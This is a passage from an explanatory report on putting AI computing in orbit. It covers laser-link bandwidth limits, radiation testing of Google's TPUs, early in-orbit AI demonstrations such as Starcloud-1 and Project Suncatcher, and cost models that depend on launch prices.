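Campbell accepts that a satellite can run an AI model, but he sees communication as the decisive obstacle. SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite has six laser links of 400 gigabits per second each, for a total of 2.4 terabits per second. Campbell told Bronsdon that these links are extremely fast for a spacecraft but "absurdly slow" for computing. Van Berkel models a rack on the ground with 72 links that total about 58 terabits per second, 24 times as much as the satellite's.

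Van Berkel, of the Technical University of Eindhoven, makes the strongest calculation on Campbell's side. He compares a data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts, both training a model with a trillion parameters. His assumptions lead to the following times for one training step:

1. The machines process a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with about 6 operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10¹⁸ operations in all. At half their peak speed, 8,000 racks finish in about 3 milliseconds.
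2. About 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes, have to cross from one half of the machines to the other. The ground network can move 28,800 terabytes per second between the halves and needs less than half a millisecond.
3. Satellites in a flat grid, with links of 100 gigabits per second to their neighbors, can move 2.25 terabytes per second between the halves. They need more than 5 seconds. In a cubic grid they can move 10 terabytes per second and need 1.2 seconds.

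The satellites would spend almost all their time waiting, and training would take hundreds to well over a thousand times as long. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models cost-effectively in orbit is "not credible" within two to three years and that even ten years looks optimistic.

He calls his model crude, and two of its assumptions strongly affect the result. If Google's 10-terabit links worked in space, the transfer would take 12 milliseconds in the cubic grid instead of 1.2 seconds. If each step also covered ten million tokens instead of one million, the computing would take 30 milliseconds and the transfer time wouldn't change. The usual methods send the data across the cubic grid three times, so the transfers would take 36 milliseconds in total, only slightly longer than the computing. These figures leave out the delays as data hops from satellite to satellite, and developers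 can't enlarge the steps indefinitely without harming the training. The calculation is a decisive objection to using today's laser links, but a much weaker one to using the links Google is trying to build.

Another possible answer is a better network. Data centers on the ground connect their racks through layers of switches, so that any half of the machines can exchange data with the other half at high speed. Pénot and Balakrishnan show that a cluster has enough unobstructed lines of sight to copy such a network, if some satellites serve only as switches. Their result is geometric and doesn't show that the lasers can carry the traffic. By their formulas, 8,000 satellites at 100-meter spacing would fill a ball a little over 3 kilometers in radius, and operators would have to aim tens of thousands of laser beams within it.

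Designers could also avoid lasers by putting more chips on one structure. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite made of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator. Copper wires would carry 800 gigabits per second across half a meter. This approach only helps with jobs that fit on one satellite.

### Answering queries

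Running a finished model takes far fewer machines than training it. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can serve a model with a trillion parameters, and he expects that one satellite will soon be enough. Each satellite could then answer queries on its own, without fast links to its neighbors, so his objection to training in orbit doesn't apply to running models there.

If a model needs several satellites, how far apart they can be depends on how the operator divides the work. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) examines two methods that data centers already use. A model first processes the whole query and then generates the answer one token at a time. In one method, different machines handle these two stages, and the first machine sends its intermediate results to the second once, as a file of 3 to 13 gigabytes. At 800 gigabits per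 second, the largest file takes about an eighth of a second to send. A distance of 1,000 kilometers adds only 3 milliseconds, so the satellites can be far apart if the link is fast.

The other method splits every layer of the model across machines, which then exchange data at each layer for every token. In a model with 94 layers, satellites 100 kilometers apart would lose 63 milliseconds per token to the travel time of light, which would limit each user to about 16 tokens per second. To produce 100 tokens per second and keep communication to a tenth of the time or less, the satellites would have to be within about 1 to 3 kilometers of each other. Google's tight formation would therefore be useful for answering queries too.

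### The connection to the ground

The laser link from a satellite to the ground carries much less data per second than the links inside a cluster. NASA set the record of 200 gigabits per second in 2023, but a link can't sustain its peak rate because the satellite passes out of view and clouds block the beam. Turyshev starts from a peak of 100 gigabits per second. He assumes that some ground station is in view 20% of the time, that technical losses leave 70% of the capacity, and that at least one of four stations has a clear sky 94% of the time. The average is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.94, or about 13 gigabits per second.

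Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, concludes that such speeds would severely hamper interactive services. For text, however, the average speed is sufficient. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so 13 gigabits per second could carry some 400 million tokens per second, far more than one rack can generate. Gaps in contact are a bigger difficulty, since users won't wait for a satellite to come back into view. Operators can close these gaps by relaying data through other satellites. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the work between a constellation close to the users, for access and light computing, and clusters in dawn-dusk orbits, for heavy computing.

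Distance adds some delay, because a user at noon or midnight can be a quarter of the way around the globe from the nearest satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit. Troch and colleagues calculate that a signal's round trip takes about 5 milliseconds for a user directly under the orbit. For a user 10,000 kilometers away, it takes about 80 milliseconds through other satellites, or 150 through optical fiber to a ground station under the orbit. Relaying the signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, would take about 520 milliseconds wherever the user is.

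Someone chatting with an AI model would hardly notice an 80-millisecond delay. It might matter for an AI agent that uses tools on Earth and needs each result before the next step. Fifty such steps would add 4 seconds through other satellites or 26 seconds through a geostationary relay. Operators could avoid much of this delay by putting the most common tools in orbit next to the model.

### Which work suits orbit

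The strongest case for computing in orbit is processing data collected there. Satellites take far more pictures than they can send down, and many of those pictures show mostly cloud. *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (2026) reports that sending only the useful findings from satellite images cut the amount of data sent by more than 99%. In one test, a 3D reconstruction reduced 306 megabytes of images to 1.57 megabytes. Operators already run AI on satellites to detect clouds and plan the satellites' activities, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026). But this work needs little power and hardly changes orbit's share of the world's computing.

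Answering text queries is the most promising large use because it takes a lot of computing but sends little data. Training also sends little data to the ground. A collection of 15 trillion tokens would take up about 60 terabytes, which an operator could upload in less than half a day at an average of 13 gigabits per second. Turyshev lists long training runs among the jobs that his ground link could support, provided the data is already in orbit. Van Berkel's objection is about the links between satellites, so it doesn't contradict Turyshev's claim.

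Services that constantly move large files to and from people or storage on Earth are poorly suited to space, as is anything that needs an answer within a few milliseconds. A bank's database and a factory robot's controls work better near the people and machines that use them.

If training stayed on the ground and used 1% of the world's computing, orbit's share could not exceed 99%, which is below the 99.999% attributed to Page. Google's researchers have written only of an eventual future in which "the majority of AI computation happens in space". Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told NPR that some uses make more sense on Earth and others in space. He added that most computing might move to orbit in the very long run.

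## Tests of AI chips on the ground and in orbit

Manufacturers design data center chips for air-conditioned buildings on the ground, where the atmosphere blocks almost all radiation from space. A chip in orbit lacks that protection. It also has to survive a violent rocket launch, and nobody can replace it if it fails. Engineers can simulate each hazard on the ground, but only a flight exposes a chip to all of them together.

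### How radiation harms chips

Radiation gradually wears out a chip. Particles that pass through it leave electric charge in the thin insulating layers of its transistors, and as the charge builds up, the transistors leak current and switch less reliably. Engineers track this damage by the total ionizing dose, the radiation energy the chip has absorbed, measured in rad (0.01 joules per kilogram) or krad (1,000 rad).

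A single particle can also disrupt or destroy a chip immediately. The particle frees a dense track of electrons, and a track that crosses a memory cell can flip the stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. A strike elsewhere on the chip can freeze it until it restarts, or create a short circuit that burns it out unless the power is cut in time. These single-event effects happen at random, so they can occur on a chip's first day in orbit.

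Error-correcting codes can protect memory. They add a few extra bits to each block of data, typically enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. The circuits that do the arithmetic usually have much less protection. A particle that strikes them can cause silent data corruption, meaning a wrong result that the system doesn't detect.

Satellite builders have long used radiation-hardened chips, which resist both types of harm. Van Berkel writes that SpaceX uses hardened parts in its Starlink satellites. But he says hardening is expensive, slows a chip down and is available only for manufacturing technology several generations old, so he rules it out for affordable AI computing. Orbital data centers will therefore depend on ordinary chips that tolerate radiation well enough.

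### Google's proton-beam test

Google's researchers tested Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. The laboratory's cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles along a spiral path, produced protons of 67 million electronvolts. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, so it covered both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The team left the cooling equipment on so that the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below to avoid the large heat sink on top. The protons lost some energy passing through a millimeter of aluminum, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board before they reached the chip.

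While the beam was on, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests that used little memory, and a complete transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots. The memory tests logged errors and continued, while the other programs stopped at the first serious error so the team could tell how much radiation it took to cause one.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used standard software for modeling radiation in space to estimate that a chip in Google's planned orbit, behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission. This dose is an estimate, although Van Berkel calls it "observed". In the beam, the chip absorbed between 2 and 1,000 rad per minute, so a five-year dose took a little over six hours at the lowest rate and 45 seconds at the highest.

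The memory was the most sensitive part, and began to show irregularities after 2 krad, 2.7 times the expected five-year dose. All the other tests kept running correctly up to 15 krad, 20 times the five-year dose, and the accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure. Suncatcher's head concluded in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) that the chips are "surprisingly radiation-hard for space applications".

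The result is good evidence that slow wear from radiation won't prevent a five-year mission, although only one chip received the full 15 krad. The margin also depends on the shielding. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, and a thinner shield would save weight but expose the chips to more radiation. Even at its lowest setting, the beam delivered radiation about 7,000 times faster than the chips would receive it in orbit, so the test couldn't reveal damage that develops over years of combined heat and radiation.

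A proton beam also lacks the heavier atomic nuclei found in cosmic rays. These are much rarer than protons, but each deposits far more energy along its path and is more likely to cause a destructive short circuit. Laboratories can test for this with heavy-ion beams.

### How often single particles cause errors

The beam caused one silent error for about every 17 rad, or roughly 130 million protons through each square centimeter of the chip. At the 150 rad a year expected in orbit, a chip that runs all the time would make a silent error about every six weeks. The table gives the same calculation for the other faults the team counted and for a group of 10,000 chips.

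| Fault | Dose per fault in the beam | One chip in orbit | 10,000 chips in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a calculation | 17 rad | every 41 days | every 6 minutes |
| Memory error that the code can't correct | 44 rad | every 107 days | every 15 minutes |
| Crash of the chip | 5,000 rad | every 33 years | every 29 hours |
| Crash of the host server | about 210 rad | every 17 months per server | every 5 hours |

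The host server is an ordinary computer that feeds data to the TPUs. Its figure combines one crash per 450 rad for the processor with one per 400 rad for the memory, and the last column assumes that four chips share a server. The memory error rate is statistically the most reliable figure, because the team counted 203 errors. The chip crash rate is probably based on only a handful of crashes.

A silent error does little harm when a chip is answering queries, because it corrupts at most one answer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect a chip answering one query per second to have on the order of one error per 3 million queries, which they think is probably acceptable.

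Training is more vulnerable because if an error corrupts the changes that one group of chips has calculated, the next averaging step spreads it to every copy of the model. A three-month training run on 10,000 chips would produce more than 20,000 silent errors. Most might be too small to matter, but a flipped bit can turn a tiny number into an enormous one. The preprint leaves the effect on training, and how well countermeasures work, to further study.

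*AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends layering several countermeasures against radiation errors. A satellite can regularly scan its memory and repair flipped bits before a second error occurs in the same block. It can save the state of a job so that a crash loses only minutes of work, check whether outputs are plausible, and repeat the most important calculations. It can also take more of these precautions in the parts of its orbit where radiation is strongest. Repeating calculations reduces efficiency the most. Doing every calculation twice halves the useful work per watt, and doing it three times, so that two correct results can override a wrong one, cuts it to a third.

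Trillium's error rates don't carry over to other chips, because the pattern of errors depends on a chip's design, its memory and the precision of its numbers. Newer manufacturing processes used to make chips less sensitive, but according to the preprint this trend ends with the 5-nanometer generation. Google would therefore have to repeat the test for each new chip it wants to fly.

### Vibration, vacuum and a laser on a bench

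During the trip into low Earth orbit, which takes about 10 minutes, the whole spacecraft accelerates at up to 10 times Earth's gravity, and single components such as the chips can experience 50 to 100 times, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). The Project Suncatcher team therefore shook the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch.

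It also tested the satellite in a thermal vacuum chamber, NPR reported. Engineers pump the air out of the chamber and heat or cool the satellite inside, which exposes hot spots that moving air would otherwise cool. Both tests are routine for satellites and can catch a loose connector or an overheating part before launch, but they are too short to show how the hardware ages.

The laser link is at an earlier stage. Google sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction between a single pair of off-the-shelf transceivers, across a short stretch of open air on a laboratory bench. The test confirms that data center equipment can communicate without a fiber, but it didn't involve keeping two moving satellites pointed at each other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that over 5 kilometers, the beam must stay within about one microradian of its target, or 5 millimeters at the far end. They consider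 this well within the ability of existing satellite lasers, which already hit targets thousands of kilometers away.

### The first AI computers in orbit

Satellites carried AI long before anyone launched a data center chip. An early European example, Phi-Sat-1, discarded cloudy pictures on board. China then went further than anyone else in linking such satellites. In May 2025 it launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. The satellites carry AI processors and have laser links designed for up to 100 gigabits per second, a hundredth of the speed Google wants. That is fast enough for their main purpose, which is to process data collected in space.

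Researchers also ran an AI model for analyzing satellite images on a computer attached to the International Space Station. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that a power fault in the camera kept the team from using live pictures, so they uploaded images instead. The model's results were identical to those it produced on the ground. Such a comparison can reveal silent errors, although a short test on one small computer would be unlikely to encounter any.

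In November 2025, the orbital data center company Starcloud launched the first well-known test of a data center chip in orbit. Its satellite, Starcloud-1, weighed 60 kilograms and carried one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have installed in huge numbers on Earth. The H100 was 100 times more powerful than any graphics chip previously flown in space, according to OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’* (2025), a summary of press coverage.

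The satellite ran Gemma, a family of language models that Google lets anyone download. NPR calls the model a version of Gemini, Google's commercial AI, but Gemma is more likely because a small company can load it onto its own hardware without Google's involvement. The infrastructure company Introl's *Complete Guide to Space-Based AI Infrastructure* reports that Starcloud also trained a model in orbit with NanoGPT.

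Introl calls this the first training of a large language model in space, but the model was small. NanoGPT is a program that many people use to learn how language models work. Its standard model has 124 million parameters, about 8,000 times fewer than the trillion-parameter model in Van Berkel's calculation, and a chip can train the smallest versions in minutes. The experiment showed that an H100 can survive a launch and do both types of AI work in orbit. Because it used only one chip, it couldn't test communication between satellites.

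The announcement also came within about six weeks of launch. If the H100 were as sensitive as Trillium and had run all that time, it would have made about one silent error. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) concludes from Starcloud-1 that high-performance AI chips can now fly as standard satellite equipment. One chip's first weeks in orbit can't support that claim, because operators normally call equipment standard after many units have worked for years.

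In April 2026, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested a more immediately useful application, software called NAVI-Orbital that ran Google's Gemma 3 on YAM-9, a satellite built by Loft Orbital. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. Users could describe in ordinary language what they were looking for, and the software found matching areas in the satellite's pictures without help from analysts on the ground, according to *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (Fernholz, 2026).

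Fernholz calls this the first reported use of a vision-language model in orbit. AInauten, a German AI newsletter, describes it more narrowly as the first time such a model analyzed images from a satellite's own sensor. It also points out that mistakes are hard to correct in orbit. An analyst can't see what the model missed unless the satellite also sends down the picture, which loses much of the benefit of analyzing it in orbit.

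NAVI-Orbital is good evidence that AI is useful on observation satellites, but it provides little evidence about moving data centers to space. The test used Gemma 3, which Google designed to run on small devices with limited power, so it needed far less electricity and cooling than a data center.

### Google's prototype

Google built its own satellite with Planet, which operates a large fleet of imaging satellites. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and holds four TPUs, and its solar panels generate up to 1 kilowatt. It launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on October 1, 2026, on Transporter-18, a SpaceX Falcon 9 flight that carried more than 100 other spacecraft. Travis Beals told NPR that the satellite was "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. Google hopes to operate it for a year.

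After spending about three weeks checking the satellite's systems, the team sent the first prompt in the last week of October, during a pass over a ground station. It asked Gemma 4, which was already on board, for a haiku about being in space. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that the poem arrived as the satellite flew over Svalbard, the Norwegian islands in the Arctic. The haiku began "Blue marble below". The team later asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's systems.

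Google announced the result on October 30. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls it the first AI response from a "data center class TPU" in orbit. This is accurate but applies only to TPUs, since Starcloud had run a Gemma model on a different data center chip almost a year earlier. The new information is that Google's own chips survived a launch and work in orbit.

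Reports differ on what limits the satellite's computing. NPR wrote on launch day that heat would limit the chips to 15 minutes at a time. Stanciuc, citing the technology news site TechCrunch, writes that the satellite has enough power for only one TPU at a time and can run it for about 20 minutes. Her account probably describes actual operation more accurately because it dates from after the three weeks of checks, but both limits may be real. A Google employee who works on Gemma also wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests that the satellite charges a battery between runs.

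Short runs make cooling much easier. If the chip and its server together drew 1 kilowatt, a 20-minute run would release 1.2 million joules of heat. Even without a radiator, 50 kilograms of aluminum could absorb that by warming 27 °C, then cool down before the next run. A data center satellite would run continuously, so it would have to shed heat as fast as its chips produce it. Google can use the prototype to test whether its heat pipes and radiators behave as predicted, but not whether they can cool four chips continuously. Beals told NPR that the radiators are already among the heaviest components on board.

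### What a year in orbit can reveal

Google now plans to measure how heat and radiation affect the chips. Its beam tests suggested that radiation matters little for answering queries and more for training, and the satellite lets the team check this in real conditions, according to *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026), which cites the same TechCrunch article.

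The check will be weak. If the satellite ran one chip for 20 minutes on each of its roughly 15 daily laps of the Earth, and received the dose that Google estimated for its planned orbit, the beam results would predict about two silent errors a year. Even if that prediction were exactly right, the satellite could easily record anything from none to five. A count of 20 would show that the beam test had missed something important. The team could collect more errors by running the chips over the South Atlantic, where the Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the surface and low satellites encounter most of their protons.

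Gradual radiation damage will be even harder to detect. In a year the chips would absorb about 150 rad, less than a tenth of the dose at which the memory first malfunctioned in the beam test. A worn-out chip would be bad news for the project, but if all four still worked after a year, that would only confirm what Google already expected.

The prototype will also provide very little data on how often chips fail for other reasons. At 20 minutes per orbit, the four chips would run for a combined total of about a fifth of a year. If 5% of chips failed per year of operation, the chance of seeing a failure would be about 1%. The failure rate is important because technicians can replace a broken TPU on Earth but not in orbit. The preprint's simplest solution is to launch spare chips. If 5% failed each year, about 77% would still work after five years, so an operator that wanted 100 working chips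 at the end would have to launch about 130.

Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that the cost and complexity of such maintenance are 10 or even 100 times greater in orbit. He also said that much of the technology has been proven at the research level. A research project can succeed with hardware that works once, so its success doesn't show that a business could keep the hardware working cheaply. The prototype's price would also be a poor guide to commercial costs, because a one-off satellite is far more expensive than one from a production line.

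### The two-satellite test planned for 2027

If the chips perform well, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them. In November 2025, Google and Planet intended to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to test the TPUs and the link together, according to Beals and ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*. Google has since put the chips into orbit ahead of that deadline, on a separate satellite. The link may come later than first planned, since the newer announcements give only the year.

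The laser link between satellites is the most distinctive part of Google's design. Сизов writes that Suncatcher is nearly alone among such projects in planning connections fast enough for several satellites to work closely together on one job. A successful test would show that the lasers can find each other, stay aligned while both satellites move and vibrate, and carry data at close to the speed reached in the lab. The most informative experiment would split one AI model between the satellites and compare how fast it runs there with how fast it runs on the same chips on Earth. At 800 gigabits per second, the link would be twice as fast as a single laser link on SpaceX's Starlink V3.

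Two satellites would still leave most of the network untested. Two satellites need only one link, but each satellite in the interior of Google's 81-satellite cluster has eight neighbors, at distances that change throughout each orbit. The cluster would also have to route data around failed satellites and keep dozens of closely spaced spacecraft from colliding. Google expects each satellite in a future cluster to carry dozens of TPUs, which would all have to run continuously. The prototype carries four and can power only one at a time.

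## Cost models: when orbit could become cheaper than Earth

Travis Beals told NPR that it "doesn't help a lot" if computing in orbit is technically possible but always too expensive. Cost models compare the price of the same amount of computing, usually 1 GW, on the ground and in orbit. Most cover five years, about how long a satellite in low orbit lasts.

### The bill on Earth

A 1 GW AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Deutsche Bank analysts used these Epoch AI figures in a model published in July 2026, according to the Chinese journalist 龙 in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*. Over five years the total is about $42.5 billion, of which $21 billion is for chips and other computing hardware and $21.5 billion is for everything else, including running costs.

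Van Berkel, who also uses data from Epoch AI, puts electricity at $0.6 billion a year. That is $600 per kilowatt a year, or about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load. Over five years, electricity makes up $3 billion of the $42.5 billion, so free sunlight would save about 7%. If a new 1 GW data center costs close to $100 billion, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently said it could, electricity's share would be about 3%.

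Five years of electricity for one kilowatt of computing costs $3,000. At the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, that would pay to launch less than one kilogram, and a satellite needs tens of kilograms for each kilowatt.

The savings therefore have to come from elsewhere. A satellite needs no grid connection, backup generators, chillers or building. In van Berkel's table, electrical equipment for 1 GW costs $14–18 billion, cooling $5–10 billion, and land and construction $7–12 billion. Orbit becomes cheaper if satellites and their launches cost less than these items and electricity combined.

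### The bill in orbit

Most of the models, including the consulting firm Bain's, assume that computing hardware costs about the same per kilowatt in orbit as on Earth. An orbital operator also has to pay for the rest of the satellite, its launch, and replacements for whatever fails.

Deutsche Bank's analysts estimate that in 2027, a general-purpose satellite without its chips would cost about $50,000 per kilowatt. With launches at $1,429 per kilogram, building and launching 1 GW of satellites would cost $115 billion, against about $20 billion for the equivalent on the ground. The satellites account for about $50 billion of the $115 billion, and the remaining $65 billion for launches implies a mass of about 45 kilograms per kilowatt.

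SpaceX charges $74 million to launch up to 22,000 kilograms on a Falcon 9, according to Turyshev, or $3,360 per kilogram if the rocket is full. Several models instead start from about $1,500 per kilogram, the figure that the Chinese journalist 董 gives for the larger Falcon Heavy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75%, which would put its own cost on a Falcon 9 at about $840 per kilogram.

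The table shows the launch cost per kilowatt for three values of satellite mass per kilowatt. Musk has claimed 10 kilograms per kilowatt for future computing satellites. Google estimates about 20 for the Starlink V2 mini, which carries no data center chips. Turyshev uses 40 for an orbital data center.

| Launch price per kilogram | 10 kg per kW | 20 kg per kW | 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9 list price) | $33,600 | $67,200 | $134,400 |
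| $1,500 (Falcon Heavy) | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $200 (Google's target) | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching the hardware costs $134,400 per kilowatt at today's Falcon 9 price and $8,000 at Google's target price. Spread over five years, those costs are about $26,900 and $1,600 a year, compared with $600 a year for electricity on Earth.

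Musk's figure, equivalent to 10 kilograms per kilowatt, would make launch a minor expense. Van Berkel uses it to calculate that launching 1 GW at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion. But Turyshev estimates that the solar panels and radiators alone would weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt, before he adds the structure, thrusters, shielding and computers.

### Starship

All the models in which orbit becomes competitive rely on Starship, SpaceX's new two-stage rocket. The lower stage is the booster, and the upper stage, called the ship, carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX already reuses the Falcon 9's booster but throws away its upper stage. It wants to recover and refly both stages of Starship.

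Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and deployed 26 Starlink V3 satellites. On its next flight, which began on November 13, it deployed 26 more, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning ship a day later, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). This was SpaceX's first catch of a ship. The company had also planned to catch the booster, but diverted it to a splashdown at sea for safety reasons. It had caught boosters on three earlier test flights, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026).

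SpaceX has recovered each stage, but never both on one flight, and the ship it caught in November is the first it could try to refly. Starship's loads have also been small. If a Starlink V3 weighs 2 metric tons, as in van Berkel's table, the 26 satellites weighed 52 tons, about a third of the 150-ton payload assumed in cost models.

The most transparent estimate of Starship's cost is in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to operate per flight:

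- If SpaceX throws away both stages, a flight costs $95 million and carries 200 tons, or $475 per kilogram.
- If each stage flies ten times, a flight costs $14 million. It carries only 150 tons because the ship needs fuel to land, so the cost is $93 per kilogram.
- At 25 flights per stage, the cost is about $51 per kilogram, and at 100 flights about $19.

Most of the saving from reuse comes from the first ten flights. The most-flown Falcon booster has flown more than 30 times, but it doesn't return from orbit. A ship returning from orbit needs a heat shield that can withstand temperatures above 1,400 °C without expensive repairs between flights.

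Other estimates for the same rocket differ widely. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate a cost of at most $60 per kilogram if SpaceX uses the components ten times. Deutsche Bank's analysts expect $4,933 at first, before SpaceX reuses the ship, then $398 with partial reuse and $170 with full reuse. These are mostly costs to SpaceX. At a 75% margin, SpaceX would charge a competitor such as Google $240 per kilogram for a launch that costs SpaceX $60, so orbit could become cheaper than Earth for SpaceX while remaining too expensive for everyone else.

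### The calculation in Google's preprint

Google's researchers ask how far launch prices would have to fall for launching a satellite to cost the same as a data center's electricity. Their example is a Starlink V2 mini, which weighs 575 kilograms and produces about 28 kilowatts. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs $115,000, or about $4,100 per kilowatt. Spread over a five-year life, that is about $810 per kilowatt per year. At $3,600 per kilogram, which they use as the current price, the annual cost is $14,700 per kilowatt.

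They estimate that energy on the ground costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, based on electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour plus 9% to 40% for cooling and other overhead. They conclude that at $200 per kilogram, launch costs could be roughly comparable to a data center's energy costs.

They expect launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram around 2035, based on a learning curve, the tendency of a product's price to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. SpaceX's lowest price fell about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it had launched, from over $30,000 per kilogram for its first rocket to about $1,800 for the Falcon Heavy, by which time it had launched about 400 tons. Reaching $200 at the same rate would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tons. At 200 tons per flight, SpaceX would need about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180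 a year for ten years. If it launched 72% less, the price would still fall to about $300, and the yearly launch cost per kilowatt would be about $1,200.

SpaceX's recent prices don't follow this curve. Van Berkel writes that SpaceX launched at least 12 Falcons a month in 2025. At about 15 tons each, that is about 2,000 tons in one year, five times the total at the curve's starting point. The curve would put today's price at about $1,000 per kilogram or less, but SpaceX still charges about $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy and more than twice that on the Falcon 9. Its own costs may well have followed the curve even though its prices haven't, since a company with hardly any competitors has little reason to pass on its savings.

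Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress that their calculation isn't a full economic analysis. It leaves out the cost of the chips, of the data center's building, and of making the satellite. Dividing the launch cost by five also ignores interest. An operator pays for a launch in advance but for electricity month by month. At 10% interest, the yearly launch cost would be about a third higher.

The comparison omits the cost of the satellite, which makes orbit look too cheap, and the cost of the building and power equipment, which makes the ground look too cheap. It is therefore unclear whether launch prices would have to fall to $200 per kilogram for orbit to become cheaper than the ground, or whether that price would be low enough.

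### A favorable model and a sceptical one

Forethought compares the full cost of 1 GW over five years. It assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every scenario. It spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years but writes off satellites after five.

| Scenario | Five-year cost | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
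| Earth, on-site solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Earth, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg and lighter hardware | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg and much lighter hardware | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Forethought concludes that computing in orbit could match the cost of computing on Earth if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram, half the price in Google's preprint and about a thirtieth of today's Falcon 9 price. Even then, orbit would be only 5% to 7% cheaper than the two cheapest options on Earth, a difference well within the uncertainty of such estimates.

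Turyshev calculates how much an operator can afford to spend on a satellite. He leaves the chips out on both sides and puts the buildings and electrical equipment they need on Earth at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Orbit can compete only if

(launch price per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kW ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kW

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the two costs in brackets can total at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and daily operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram. Turyshev concludes that general computing in orbit for users on Earth isn't competitive under his baseline assumptions and would become so only with very cheap launches and light, long-lived satellites.

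The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 launches of 150 tons each carry 4 GW into orbit. That is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, almost exactly Turyshev's figure. Launches at $100 per kilogram would also pass Turyshev's test if the satellites were cheap enough to build.

Turyshev and Forethought differ mainly over what launches and satellites will cost. Turyshev compares his limit with a price customers pay today, while Forethought expects the price to fall by more than 90%. Forethought also seems to expect cheap satellites. If its $250 scenario uses 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellite without its chips costs only about $6,000 per kilowatt. Deutsche Bank's analysts expect $13,000 in 2029, when they assume SpaceX will deploy its first generation of computing satellites. With satellites at that price, Forethought's $100 scenario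 would cost almost $50 billion, and orbit would be more expensive than every option on Earth.

Radiators account for part of the difference in mass. Forethought expects them to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which means about 6 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt. Turyshev allows 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt. The radiators on the International Space Station shed only 13 watts per kilogram. Nobody has flown radiators as light as Forethought expects at the necessary scale, though Forethought cites promising NASA ground tests.

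### What the banks and consultants find

The range of published results looks enormous, partly because the models don't count the same things.

| Model | Orbit's cost relative to Earth now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, reported by 龙 (without chips) | about 6 times | 1.2 times in 2029, 0.6 times in 2032 |
| SemiAnalysis (total cost) | about 4 times | 1.3 times by the early 2030s, equal in the late 2030s |
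| Barclays, reported by 董 (probably without chips) | more than 3 times | no threat to data centers on Earth for ten years |
| BCG (total cost over 20 years) | 2.5 to 3 times | about 1.5 times in ten years, 1.1 to 1.2 at best |

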